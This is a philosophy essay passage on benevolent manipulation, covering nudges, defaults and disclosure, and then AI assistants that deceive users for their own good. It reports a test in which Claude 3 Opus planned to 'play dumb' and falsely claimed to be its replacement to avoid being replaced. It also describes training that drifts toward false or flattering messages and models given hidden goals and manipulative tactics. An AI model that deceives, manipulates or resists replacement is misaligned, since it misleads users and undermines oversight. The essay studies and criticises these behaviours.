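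Selective publication was also central to a 2022 dispute. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and estimated the average effect of nudging at a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such cheap measures. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data, correcting for missing unfavorable results, and got 0.04, which they could not clearly distinguish from zero. Since the studies covered very different techniques, even a correct average would be a poor guide to the effect of any one technique.

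If a nudge has the 1.4-percentage-point effect that DellaVigna and Linos found, a health service that uses it on 1,000 patients gets about 14 more of them to run. This small benefit has to be weighed against whatever is wrong with nudging all 1,000. Whether the other 986 have any complaint depends on whether a failed attempt to manipulate people wrongs them.

Defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, can be much more powerful. In *For Your Own Good*, Lichtenberg (2016) cites a retirement plan where participation rose from 49 to 86 percent when employees had to opt out rather than opt in. She also cites an online experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, in which 42 percent of participants agreed to donate when they had to opt in and 82 percent remained donors when they had to opt out. The opt-out result was close to the 79 percent who said yes when they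 simply had to choose.

Critics often assume that defaults work only because people don't notice them. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this with a hypothetical advance directive, a form in which people say what treatment they want if they become too ill to speak for themselves. The form came with answers already checked, which favored comfort for some participants and, for others, prolonging life as much as possible, even if that meant more pain.

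Hagmann (2014), one of the researchers, explained in a talk that they told participants the study was about defaults and that different people had received different ones. Some participants read this before they filled in the form, and the rest read it afterward and then filled in the form again. The defaults still influenced people's answers. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reported a similar result in 2018 from an experiment on contributions to climate protection. Telling people about a default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken the default's effect.

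These results remove one excuse for secrecy, since a hospital or pension fund apparently loses little by being open about its defaults. But they also cast doubt on how much the warning helps the people who receive it. In the directive experiment, the disclosure made clear that the checked boxes carried no advice, so participants probably didn't stick with the default because they took it as a recommendation, which would have been a sensible reason. Perhaps they had no firm views about a hypothetical illness and were happy to leave the boxes as they were, in which case the warning gave them all the control they wanted. Or perhaps they wanted to correct for the default but didn't know how far it had moved them, in which case they knew about an influence they still could not resist.

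People can also be wrong about what influences them even when nothing is hidden from them. In a 2008 study that Dowding and Oprea discuss, Jessica Nolan and colleagues hung notices on the doors of Californian homes, giving different reasons to save electricity. The notice saying that most neighbors were already saving reduced consumption the most, but residents ranked their neighbors' habits as the least important reason.

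### If some influence is unavoidable

Lichtenberg's defense of nudges does not depend on disclosure. She thinks people who have to present a choice cannot avoid influencing it, and she illustrates this with a story the legal scholar William Simon tells about his early career. Simon was defending Mrs. Jones, a housekeeper in her sixties charged with leaving the scene of a minor accident, who had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. He insisted that the decision was hers. He went through the deal's advantages and then its disadvantages, ending with the remark that accepting "wouldn't be total justice," and she was ready to refuse. She accepted after a more experienced colleague went over the same considerations but put the drawbacks of a trial last, described the slight risk of jail in a little more detail and left out the remark about justice.

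Neither lawyer lied, and each had to put the points in some order. Lichtenberg concludes that informing people and nudging them can almost never be separated in practice. She adds that nudging must be permissible, because nobody can have a duty to avoid what is unavoidable.

The argument shows that Simon had to choose some order, but not that he was entitled to choose whichever order would get Mrs. Jones to do what he wanted. Similarly, a subway passenger can't avoid bumping into people but may not use this to push a rival out of the door. Renzo gives a similar reply. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* adds that policymakers who intentionally intervene in people's lives take on responsibilities that nobody has for the effects of an accidental arrangement. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch go further, saying that someone who shapes a choice on purpose imposes his will on the chooser.

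Lichtenberg answers that "imposes" is too strong a word for an influence people can escape. She adds that if public bodies refuse to nudge, companies like PepsiCo will put their own products at the front of the cafeteria. This is a fair point in favor of moving the fruit to eye level, since doing so may replace one intentional influence with a more benevolent one. But it is only a reason to prefer one nudger to another, not a reason for the cafeteria to keep quiet about what it is doing.

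Unavoidable influence is, if anything, a reason for more disclosure. Simon could have warned Mrs. Jones that people tend to be swayed by whatever they hear last, or gone through the list again in reverse. Ilan can tell Mara that the cello has to stand somewhere and explain why he chose that spot. He can't defend his forged message as unavoidable, since he could easily have chosen not to write it.

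### Who has to be told?

In *Judging Nudging* (2017), Nys and Engelen defend health nudges against the charge of manipulation. They argue that nudges need not be manipulative, and that manipulative ones can be justified, for instance when they preserve people's autonomy. They also argue that even a nudge that violates some people's autonomy can be legitimate if it results from a genuinely democratic procedure.

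The cello by the chair fits the first step fairly well. In a later article on moral nudges, Engelen and Nys argue that a well-designed nudge can make people more attentive to the right reasons for acting. Seeing the cello might do this for Mara by reminding her that she likes playing it. Tonya's case fits the second step, because Irving helps her keep to her own decision.

The last step relies on public approval, which is different from telling each person. A parliament that debates a default for organ donation makes it public, but many citizens will never hear of the debate, and some who do will have opposed the policy. Dowding and Oprea similarly propose to judge manipulative policies by how much weight citizens give to autonomy and to welfare, and they expect the typical American voter to strike a different balance from the typical Swedish voter. But a Swede who cares more about autonomy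 than most would still live under a policy designed for the typical Swede. A vote can authorize the government to nudge her without showing that she accepts it. To show that, the government would have to write to her, as Singapore does, and make it easy to opt out.

Ilan has no parliament to approve his plan, so only Mara can. Telling her on Monday that he will leave the cello by her chair all week gives her a chance to refuse, which she doesn't get if he just decides for himself that she wouldn't mind. If he tells her only after she has played, she can be angry or grateful, but it is too late to refuse. On Enoch's view, even an open nudge may make her choice a little less her own. But if she tells him to go ahead, because she would never get the cello out of the cupboard herself, the plan is partly hers.

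## Can AI systems manipulate people for their own good?

Ilan has a plan, so he can tell Mara what it is. Suppose she turns instead to a chatbot on her phone that sends reminders and talks with her in the evenings, and asks it to get her practicing again. One night it tells her, falsely, that her old quartet has been asking after her, and she plays for an hour. Nobody at the company that makes the chatbot wrote this message or has heard of Mara. The software produced it because messages like it had got other people to practice.

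The message is as false as Ilan's forgery, and the hour does her as much good. But it is not obvious who, if anyone, manipulated her.

### Does manipulation require intentions?

Most philosophers who define manipulation assume that manipulators have intentions. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) distinguish a general requirement that a manipulator be capable of forming intentions from a specific requirement that he have an intention with a particular content. Noggle's early theory includes a specific requirement, because his manipulators try to move a belief, desire or emotion away from its ideal. To support the general requirement, Jongepier and Klenk cite Baron's invented apology, in which someone says he is very sorry for manipulating you but didn't mean to and had no idea he was doing it. Baron thinks the apology sounds strange because it treats manipulation as something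 one can do unintentionally. We also blame people for manipulating us, and it makes little sense to blame something that cannot intend anything.

If the general requirement is right and the assistant has no intentions, it can't manipulate Mara, but people can still use it to manipulate her. That answer is good enough when a swindler gets a chatbot to write his lies, but it works less well here because the company, though it wants Mara to practice, had no particular message in mind. A boss who tells a salesman to meet his target and never asks how is in a similar position, except that the salesman intends his lies. Perhaps nobody acted manipulatively toward Mara on Noggle's theory, since nobody tried to give her a belief they thought was false. That conclusion changes if the company reads its logs, notices what its most successful messages have in common and lets the assistant keep sending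 them.

It is also uncertain how closely a machine's planning can resemble an intention. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, reproduce part of a test that Meinke and colleagues ran in 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The researchers told the model to defend its goal at all costs, then let it see messages suggesting that a new model would replace it. The model wrote in its reasoning that the best approach might be to "play dumb", and then claimed to be the replacement. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intentions has to decide whether this kind of planning is enough. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, denies that the appearance of planning shows that a system has the mental states of a human agent. Mara's assistant may have done no planning at all, if it only repeats what worked before.

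Skeptics can still say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, just as we say that a chess program sets a trap even though it doesn't want to win. We can then call what the assistant does to Mara manipulation without implying that it has a mind or deserves blame. But the moral objections to manipulation may not apply in this looser sense. If manipulation is wrong because the manipulator shows contempt, for example, a machine that can't feel contempt may not wrong Mara in that way, though a company that uses it on her might.

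### Careless machines and unjust influence

Intentions of a full-blown kind matter less if manipulation is careless influence. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, sets out two conditions for acting manipulatively:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

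Parents who are sure that a child has good reasons to do something can still manipulate the child into doing it because, as with the cafeteria manager, only the method determines whether the influence is manipulative. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible with young children.

Mara's assistant seems to fit the second condition, since it picked the message for its record and the choice didn't depend on showing her a reason. But we normally say that someone disregards a thing only if he could have paid attention to it. A kitchen timer takes no account of Mara's reasons either, and it doesn't manipulate her when it rings. Klenk had argued that technology counts as manipulative because it cannot care about our reasons, but in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) he thinks this inability might instead mean that technology is not the kind of thing that can be either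 manipulative or non-manipulative.

One way around the problem is to ask whether the assistant would have sent the same message even if the message had revealed no reason to Mara. Klenk describes a typical manipulator's thinking in similar terms, and we can ask the question about software without settling whether it has a mind. The timer has only one ring, so there is nothing to compare it with. An assistant chooses among thousands of messages, and engineers can find out whether its choice depends on Mara's reasons. On this reading, carelessness is a feature of how the system selects its messages. That fits machines well, but it no longer supports blaming the assistant as we would blame a careless friend.

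In the chapter on injustice, Klenk goes further and argues that a person's behavior is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever is responsible. In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), an android called Ava pretends to love an engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Klenk thinks Caleb was manipulated even if Ava had no intentions, because the seduction violated one of his rights and explains what he did. Less advanced technology, such as a recommendation system, can also contribute to an injustice if people are entitled to the truth and it makes them more likely to believe falsehoods. Mara could therefore be manipulated without a manipulator.

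Klenk contrasts his view with arguments that list the conditions for manipulating someone and then point out that machines don't meet them, citing chapters by Gorin, by Sven Nyholm, and by Jessica Pepp and colleagues. He thinks such arguments miss the point if someone can be manipulated when nothing meets those conditions.

His account may be too broad. It implies that if a city builds its underpasses so low that some residents can't get to a public beach, the architecture manipulates them, whereas most people would say that it shuts them out. The account also depends heavily on what counts as explaining behavior in the right way. Klenk borrows Enoch's example of a hostage who is locked in a cellar with nothing but a piano, starts playing to pass the time, and comes to love it. He denies that her passion is manipulated, although it began with an injustice. He suggests that the injustice isn't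 essential if she already had the desire or would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice.

This gives a mixed result for Mara. If she has wanted to play for months, the false message manipulated her belief about the quartet but not her desire to play, because it did not create that desire. If she was content with her videos and the message made her want to play, it manipulated her desire as well. That seems about right, and it agrees with the common view that it is worse to change someone's ends than to help her with the ends she has.

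Whether the assistant has intentions matters more for whom Mara can blame than for what happened to her. On any of these views, she has a false belief about her friends, and she took out the cello because of it. Klenk accepts that manipulation without a manipulator may leave nobody fully to blame. He recommends asking what the people who invent and sell such systems should do to prevent manipulation.

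### How a good target can favor bad means

A company can end up with a manipulative assistant without wanting one. Suppose everyone who uses the practice assistant has said they want to play more, and the company scores each message by whether the user plays that evening. One message repeats a reason the user has given, such as that she sleeps better after playing. Another says that her old friends have been asking about her, which the assistant has no grounds for believing. Users play on 30 evenings in 100 after the honest message and 36 in 100 after the unfounded one, so the unfounded one scores higher.

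At first the assistant sends each message half the time. Every week it adjusts the shares in proportion to how well each message did, so the ratio of false messages to honest ones grows by a factor of 36/30, or 1.2. After *n* weeks the ratio is 1.2ⁿ to 1:

| Weeks | Share of messages that are false | Evenings with practice, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.0 |
| 5 | 71% | 34.3 |
| 10 | 86% | 35.2 |
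| 20 | 97% | 35.8 |

The false message has to work only modestly better than the honest one for the assistant to end up sending it almost every time. Yet an assistant that sent only false messages would get people to practice on just six more evenings in 100 than one that sent only honest messages. That small gain is the only benefit the company could weigh against deceiving its users. The company might never notice that it had a choice, because its figures would show only that people were practicing more.

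If the honest message had worked better, the same process would have replaced the false one with it. Mara would then receive only true and relevant reasons, and on most trickery accounts nobody would be manipulating her. On the careless-influence account, the assistant would still be at fault, because it would have sent the false message if that had worked. It would be odd for Mara to complain about the true message she got, but she would have good reason not to rely on the next one.

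Developers train modern chatbots in a way that has some of the same effect, although chatbots do not choose from a fixed list. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may reward models for manipulating users. They also cite studies in which training models on whether users had been convinced made the models more persuasive.

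The behavior that training favors will depend on what the company measures. An assistant rewarded when users report a better mood right after a conversation will probably learn to flatter them. If the target is hours of sleep, it may learn to exaggerate the dangers of a late night. A study assistant might invent a deadline. The user may well sleep, learn or feel better as a result, but Klenk makes the general point that influence aimed at good ends such as health, learning and emotional well-being can still use manipulative means.

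Sulking to influence someone is also worse when a chatbot does it than when a friend does. Klenk argues that generative AI invites users to experience its output as if it came from someone with intentions and understanding, so a message saying that the assistant was sad when Mara skipped her practice might work well. When Ilan sulks, he really is upset, which is why some accounts don't count his sulking as trickery. If the assistant has no feelings, its message misleads Mara as well as pressuring her.

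The company could subtract points for claims that the assistant has no grounds for. In the example, the false message scores six points higher than the honest one, so any penalty above six would make the honest one score higher, if the company catches every false claim. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to be more than twelve. Training may also produce messages that have the same effect without asserting anything false. "I bet your friends would love to hear you play" is hard to call false, though it may leave Mara with much the same impression.

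### Evidence or other means?

The example assumes that a chatbot can change what people believe and do. Experiments have shown that chatbots can do this, at least in the short term, but many of the largest effects seem to have come from giving people information.

In 2024, Costello and colleagues had 2,190 people discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4, which they had instructed to reduce the participants' belief in it. After three rounds of conversation, belief had fallen by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. Bengio and colleagues cite the study as an example of arguably beneficial persuasion.

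Their excerpt from one conversation suggests how it worked. A participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have melted the steel in the Twin Towers. GPT-4 agreed that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel, but explained that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius and can give way without melting. This is a good reason, and it answers the participant's own argument. The study is therefore better evidence that AI can help people by reasoning with them than by manipulating them. The researchers had fixed the conclusion in advance, but that doesn't make the persuasion manipulative, because anyone who sets out to correct a mistake does the same.

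Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion on 76,977 people and found a shift of about 12 percentage points on policy issues, according to Bengio and colleagues. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.8 points, and tailoring messages to the individual also had small effects. The amount of factual material in the replies mattered most, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which also cites similar findings by Lin and colleagues among voters in the United States, Canada and Poland.

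Factual claims can be false, however. A reply with ten specific claims may be convincing because it sounds well informed, and training a model only to convince people does not teach it to leave out false ones. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers still don't know whether AI systems are equally good at producing true and false beliefs. Convincing someone with true and relevant claims is rational persuasion, but if the model made some of the claims up, it is trickery that looks like rational persuasion to the person reading it.

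In another experiment in the *International AI Safety Report*, 1,506 people wrote about social media with an AI system that suggested wording favoring one side, without arguing for it. After about five minutes, their views had moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30 percent had noticed the bias. The suggestions may have reminded some people of points they found convincing, but others probably just finished sentences they would not have started. An assistant could use the same method to help someone. If Mara kept a diary on her phone, the assistant might keep suggesting phrases about how much she misses the cello.

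### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to study manipulation separately from persuasion. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and health. In the health experiments, people chose between two fictional supplements for a problem such as poor sleep. One was more effective and the other less risky. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after either reading cards that favored one option or exchanging at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model.

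The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, which was to promote one of the options. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The published counts show how many people who had leaned the other way switched to the side that the cards or the model favored:

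| Topic | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, the model beat the cards easily, but telling it to manipulate people had no detectable effect on how many switched. On health, the model beat the cards only when told to manipulate. Health is also where people are most likely to defend manipulating someone for her own good, so the result might seem to show that manipulation is sometimes necessary.

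There are other explanations. In the health experiments, people rated the knowledge of the model given only a goal at 2.78 out of 5, much lower than on other topics and below the 3.32 they gave the model told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on medical topics may have made the goal-only model repetitive and dull. The instruction to manipulate may therefore have helped partly by making the model more engaging. The cards were also unusually persuasive on health, perhaps because they looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements. The manipulation did not detectably change what people did. In all three groups, about one in ten gave up some of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement.

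The study could not completely separate the two kinds of influence, because its measure of success counts everyone who changed their mind, whether the model gave them a good argument or made them feel guilty. It also could not show that manipulation benefits people, since the supplements didn't exist and neither was clearly the better choice.

The study is more informative about how manipulation can arise unplanned. The researchers had another AI model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when Gemini had only a goal. In a further test with simulated users, the figures were 64.5 and 22.3 percent. When the researchers told the model just to help the user reach a decision, the rate was 1.9 percent. So giving the model a side to promote was enough to produce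 a good deal of manipulation, even without instructions to manipulate.

These rates are rough. The model that did the counting was right on about 95 percent of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a deliberately difficult set. Still, the difference between 1.9 and 22.3 percent is large. A company that tells its assistant to get Mara practicing has given it this kind of goal.

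People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to change them when it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because the model might have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade the person. But if guilt is ineffective, an assistant that learns from results will tend to drop it and keep the tactics that work. Those could include turning Mara against her other sources of advice, which is no kinder than making her feel guilty.

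### Benevolent cases that evaluations can miss

Whether a test would catch Mara's assistant depends on how the test's designers define manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This rule would probably allow an assistant to get Mara to play the cello by making up messages from her friends, since it is hard to find any significant harm.

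Akbulut and colleagues do better in this respect. They use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, but they count harm in the process as well as in the outcome, and hold that manipulation always harms the process because it undermines people's reasoning. A guilt trip that sends someone to bed on time would therefore still count. But they define manipulation as "deliberately" undermining honesty, transparency or autonomy, and nobody did so deliberately in Mara's case. They also looked for only eight tactics. These include false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform, but not flattery or comforting falsehoods, which an assistant that learns to make people feel better would be likely to use. The message about the quartet might not match any of the eight.

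Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This definition doesn't require harm, so it covers the false message, but it doesn't cover an assistant that openly pesters Mara nine times a day. They also warn that attempts to reduce manipulation could make AI systems less useful, for example in education. A tutor that could never time its messages or express enthusiasm would be a poor one, so evaluators need a way to tell encouragement from manipulation.

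Evaluators could change the facts and see whether the messages change. They could set up two users who are alike except that only one has friends who have been asking after her. If the assistant sends both users the message about the quartet, the message does not depend on whether it is true. Evaluators could also have a user mention that her wrist hurts. If the assistant keeps urging her to practice, it is pursuing the company's measure at the expense of her good. Neither test requires deciding whether the assistant has intentions or waiting until someone is harmed.

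An assistant could pass both tests and still choose which true things to say purely by their effect. It might tell Mara every week about a friend who plays beautifully, because envy gets her to practice, and never mention that the same friend would be happy to play duets with her. To catch this, evaluators would have to look at what the assistant leaves out as well as what it says.

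## Do scale and opacity make benevolent manipulation by AI worse?

Ilan forged one message to one friend. If the company behind Mara's practice assistant has a million users, its software might send most of them a false message like the one Mara got, all on the same evening. Many people would call this worse than what Ilan did, but they could mean either that the message Mara got is worse or that steering so many people this way is worse.

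Mara's message is no worse if a million other users are deceived too, because her false belief about the quartet affects her evening in the same way. A million friends who each forged one message would tell as many lies as the company. But the company's lies all come from one decision about how to train and run the assistant, and that decision can be far worse than Ilan's even if no single message is worse than his forgery. Opacity can make the single message worse as well, because it affects whether Mara can find out what happened and object.

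### More people, more benefit

Scale multiplies both the good and the harm that manipulation does. In the earlier example, the false message produced six more evenings of practice in 100 than the honest one. With a million users, 60,000 more people would practice each night, but the company would also tell a million lies a night. Because both figures grow at the same rate, adding users can't justify the deception if the benefit doesn't justify deceiving one user.

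At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. But scale makes a difference of its own only where the combined effect on many people differs from the sum of the effects on each person.

### When everyone gets the same mistake

Suppose a thousand advisers each steer 1,000 people toward what they think is good for them, and each adviser has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On average, 100 advisers are wrong and mislead 100,000 people. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5 advisers, so the total rarely strays far from the average. Now suppose one system steers the same million people and also has a 10 percent chance of being wrong:

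| | A thousand independent advisers | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misleading any given person | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of people misled | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| What usually happens | Between about 81,000 and 119,000 people go wrong (19 times in 20) | Nobody goes wrong (9 times in 10) |
| Chance of misleading everyone | Practically zero | 10% |

Mara runs the same risk either way, so she has no special complaint against the single system. The difference matters when a mistake harms each person more as more people share it. Suppose the bad advice injures people's knees, and the country's physiotherapists can treat 200,000 people. With the thousand advisers, everyone who gets hurt will almost certainly get treatment. With the single system, there is a 10 percent chance that 800,000 people go without, which is 80,000 on average.

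This risk arises when a mistake is shared, and human advisers can share mistakes too. For generations, doctors who had learned from the same teachers and textbooks prescribed bed rest for back pain. A single system can also make mistakes that affect only one person. If Mara's assistant doesn't detect that her wrist is sore, it may not make the same mistake about anyone else. Its mistakes about what makes an evening worthwhile are more likely to affect everyone, because they probably come from the measure the company chose.

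Giving many people the same mistaken advice also does more damage through manipulation than through honest persuasion, because a trick that works on everyone gives them no chance to notice that the advice doesn't suit them.

The usual reply is that one system is easier to audit and correct. The part about correction is convincing, because engineers can change the system overnight, whereas somebody would have to track down each of the hundred mistaken advisers. If correcting the system takes a year and correcting the advisers takes ten years, the system causes an average of 100,000 person-years of bad advice and the advisers cause a million.

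But somebody has to notice the mistake first. If 900 advisers are right and 100 are wrong, people can compare how they are getting on. They can't do that when everyone has had the same advice, unless the company deliberately leaves some users alone.

Auditing even one system can also be hard. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where thirty experts discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It points out that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, even if the decisive step came earlier, and that another company may hold the records needed to reconstruct that step. Detailed records also threaten privacy, because an auditor who wants to know why the assistant mentioned the quartet may have to read what Mara has confided to it.

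### Many people steered into the same life

Even if steering made each of a million people better off, they could still lose something collectively. Suppose a choir has 20 members, needs at least 15 to keep going, and gives each member 4 units of well-being. An assistant gets six of them to take up running instead, which gives them 5 units each, so they gain 6 units in total. But the choir folds, and if the other 14 find nothing to replace it, they lose 4 units each, or 56 in total. Someone who assessed each act of steering separately would see only the benefits to the people steered.

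Variety also helps people discover which ways of living are worthwhile, as Mill argued, because they can see others try different ones. If an assistant steers nearly everyone toward the activities that have raised people's well-being most so far, fewer people will discover something better.

How much variety is lost depends on the design. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) warn that robots that adapt to whoever is in front of them without modeling that person individually often reflect assumptions about an "average" user and can obscure individual differences. An assistant that knew its users well might instead send one of them to a hurdy-gurdy class she would never have thought of.

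Honest persuasion could empty the choir too. But if the six singers hear the case for running, they can weigh it against what they would be leaving, including the other fourteen people. A trick that makes them ashamed of their fitness is less likely to prompt them to weigh the two.

### Domination by a well-meaning company

Unlike any of Mara's friends, the company also has the power to change what a million people hear about their own evenings by changing one piece of software. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has a theory of why such power is objectionable even when its holder is kind. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes deceiving people about their options and manipulating how they understand those options.

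On this view, a person can be dominated without anyone interfering with her. The traditional example is a Roman slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave still acts only with his master's permission. Pettit adds that a person may not realize until afterward that she was in someone's power.

So the company may dominate Mara even if its assistant has never told her anything false, as long as it could start tomorrow and nothing would stop it. Domination is therefore an objection to the arrangement that made the message about the quartet possible, and it would remain even if the company had better intentions. It doesn't explain what was wrong with the message itself.

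Ilan could also deceive Mara whenever he liked, but it would be strange to say he dominates her. Pettit can explain the difference, because he allows that social norms and fear of ostracism can keep a powerful person in check. If Ilan forged messages regularly, Mara would probably catch him, and their friends would hear about it. The company's users mostly don't know one another and may never discover what the software did, so these checks work poorly on the company.

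Mara can delete the app, which makes her less dependent than the slave, but leaving may not be easy. Klenk mentions "update blues", the grief some people feel when a company changes a chatbot they have grown attached to. If she has talked to the assistant every night for two years, the company has more power over her than over someone who installed it yesterday.

One can also doubt that evenings are important enough for domination over them to be objectionable. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs and associating with others, but that people can relate as equals without protection against every trivial interference. A company that could occasionally trick people into eating salad would hardly threaten their standing as free citizens, but it might if it could influence whom they trust, what work they do and how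 they spend most of their free time.

Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the more basic complaint is about subordination, or ranking below another person. Subordination requires the people involved to be aware of the difference in power, and it holds only between individual human beings. So a company's hidden influence may not subordinate anyone. If Mara can still complain about the company's unchecked power, her complaint is some reason to prefer Pettit's account.

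### Not knowing that, how or for whom

Mara's health insurer gives her a free app that encourages her to look after herself. She may take its reminders for neutral information and not realize that the app is influencing her. She may know that it influences her but not how, for example that it has learned to mention her late father's heart attack whenever she skips a walk. Or she may know both but not whose interests the influence serves.

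This last question usually seems unimportant, since healthy customers save an insurer money and Mara wants to be healthy. But suppose she tells the app that her knee hurts, and it replies soothingly that sore knees usually get better on their own and that she should wait six weeks before seeing anyone. That could be good advice, or the insurer could be avoiding the cost of a scan.

Suppose 1,000 customers get this message, of whom 950 would recover anyway and 50 have an injury that an early scan would have caught. If a scan costs $500 and everyone would otherwise have had one, the insurer saves up to $500,000. The 950 find that the app was right and may well be grateful. Their satisfaction doesn't show whose interests the message served, because a caring doctor or a stingy insurer could have sent the same one.

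An auditor could find out with the kind of paired test described earlier, using two imaginary customers who differ only in whether the insurer or an employer pays for the scan. Mara can't run this test because she has only her own case to go on. She can't find out by asking the app either, because it could give the same reassuring answer in both cases.

She has other evidence about Ilan. She has known him for years, can question him, and can ask the quartet whether they wrote to her. Jongepier and Klenk's *Introduction and overview of chapters* (2022) compares online manipulation with *Othello*, where Emilia finally exposes Iago's plot. They think few people play Emilia's role online, and that people who learn of online manipulation often feel confusion, powerlessness or fatigue instead of the anger they would have felt at a person.

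To contest an influence, a person has to know that it happened, what was objectionable about it and who is responsible. If Mara doesn't know that the app uses her father's heart attack for its effect on her, she can't ask the insurer to stop using it. The insurer may mean well, but she can't correct it if it has misjudged what she would accept.

People may need more than a general knowledge that a product is designed to steer them. Jongepier and Klenk point out that a runner can know that her smartwatch is designed to steer her, but lose sight of this while trying to beat her own record. They mention research on adding friction to such products, so that people have a moment to ask whether they want to continue.

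### What a label tells people

Lawmakers have concentrated on making sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required this of chatbot providers since August 2, 2026. AI labels seem to have little effect on how persuasive a message is.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they had an AI label. Both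 results could be right, since a reader can think less of an argument and still be persuaded by it.

A label that discloses a chatbot's persuasive purpose reduces its influence more than one that only identifies it as an AI. In an experiment for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who also read that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and hide this aim, and how it would try to persuade them. The AI label alone probably failed because at least 98 percent of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

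This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to resist hidden influence, but the chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence, so the warning may have led people to discount good arguments along with bad ones. It also made them think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. A benevolent company with an honest assistant could therefore lose some of its good influence by announcing its purpose, which gives it a motive to keep quiet.

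Labels could matter more where people believe they are talking to a person. For several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a trauma counselor and a rape victim. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unworkable and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

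The researchers wanted knowledge that would benefit society rather than the people they were arguing with, so this was not benevolent manipulation in the strict sense. But it shows how secret persuasion for a good end looks to the people it targets. The forum's members could not refuse to take part, and they could not tell these comments from a propagandist's. Labeling the comments as AI-generated would also have helped members judge the arguments, because a survivor's account of her own experience is no longer evidence once readers learn that nobody had the experience.

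### Exposing the tactics

People can learn little from labels about how an influence works. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that explains it. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward something harmful, such as taking large risks with their savings. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface for about half of the participants marked manipulative replies, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others.

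The tool could identify the tactics because it drew on the plan the chatbot had to make before each reply. Mara's insurer is unlikely to give her access to anything equivalent. When the researchers tried to have an AI model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its answers hardly matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. So the experiment shows that people can use information about the tactics when they have it, but not that an outsider can reliably provide it.

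Even with the warnings on their screens, participants challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one message in twenty. They disputed what it said far more often. Disputing the advice was reasonable when it was bad, but would help less against an insurer whose advice is good for most people and bad for a few. The study also tested only harmful aims, so it doesn't show how people would react to learning that a chatbot had been tricking them into something good for them, such as going to bed on time.

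### Transparency that manipulates

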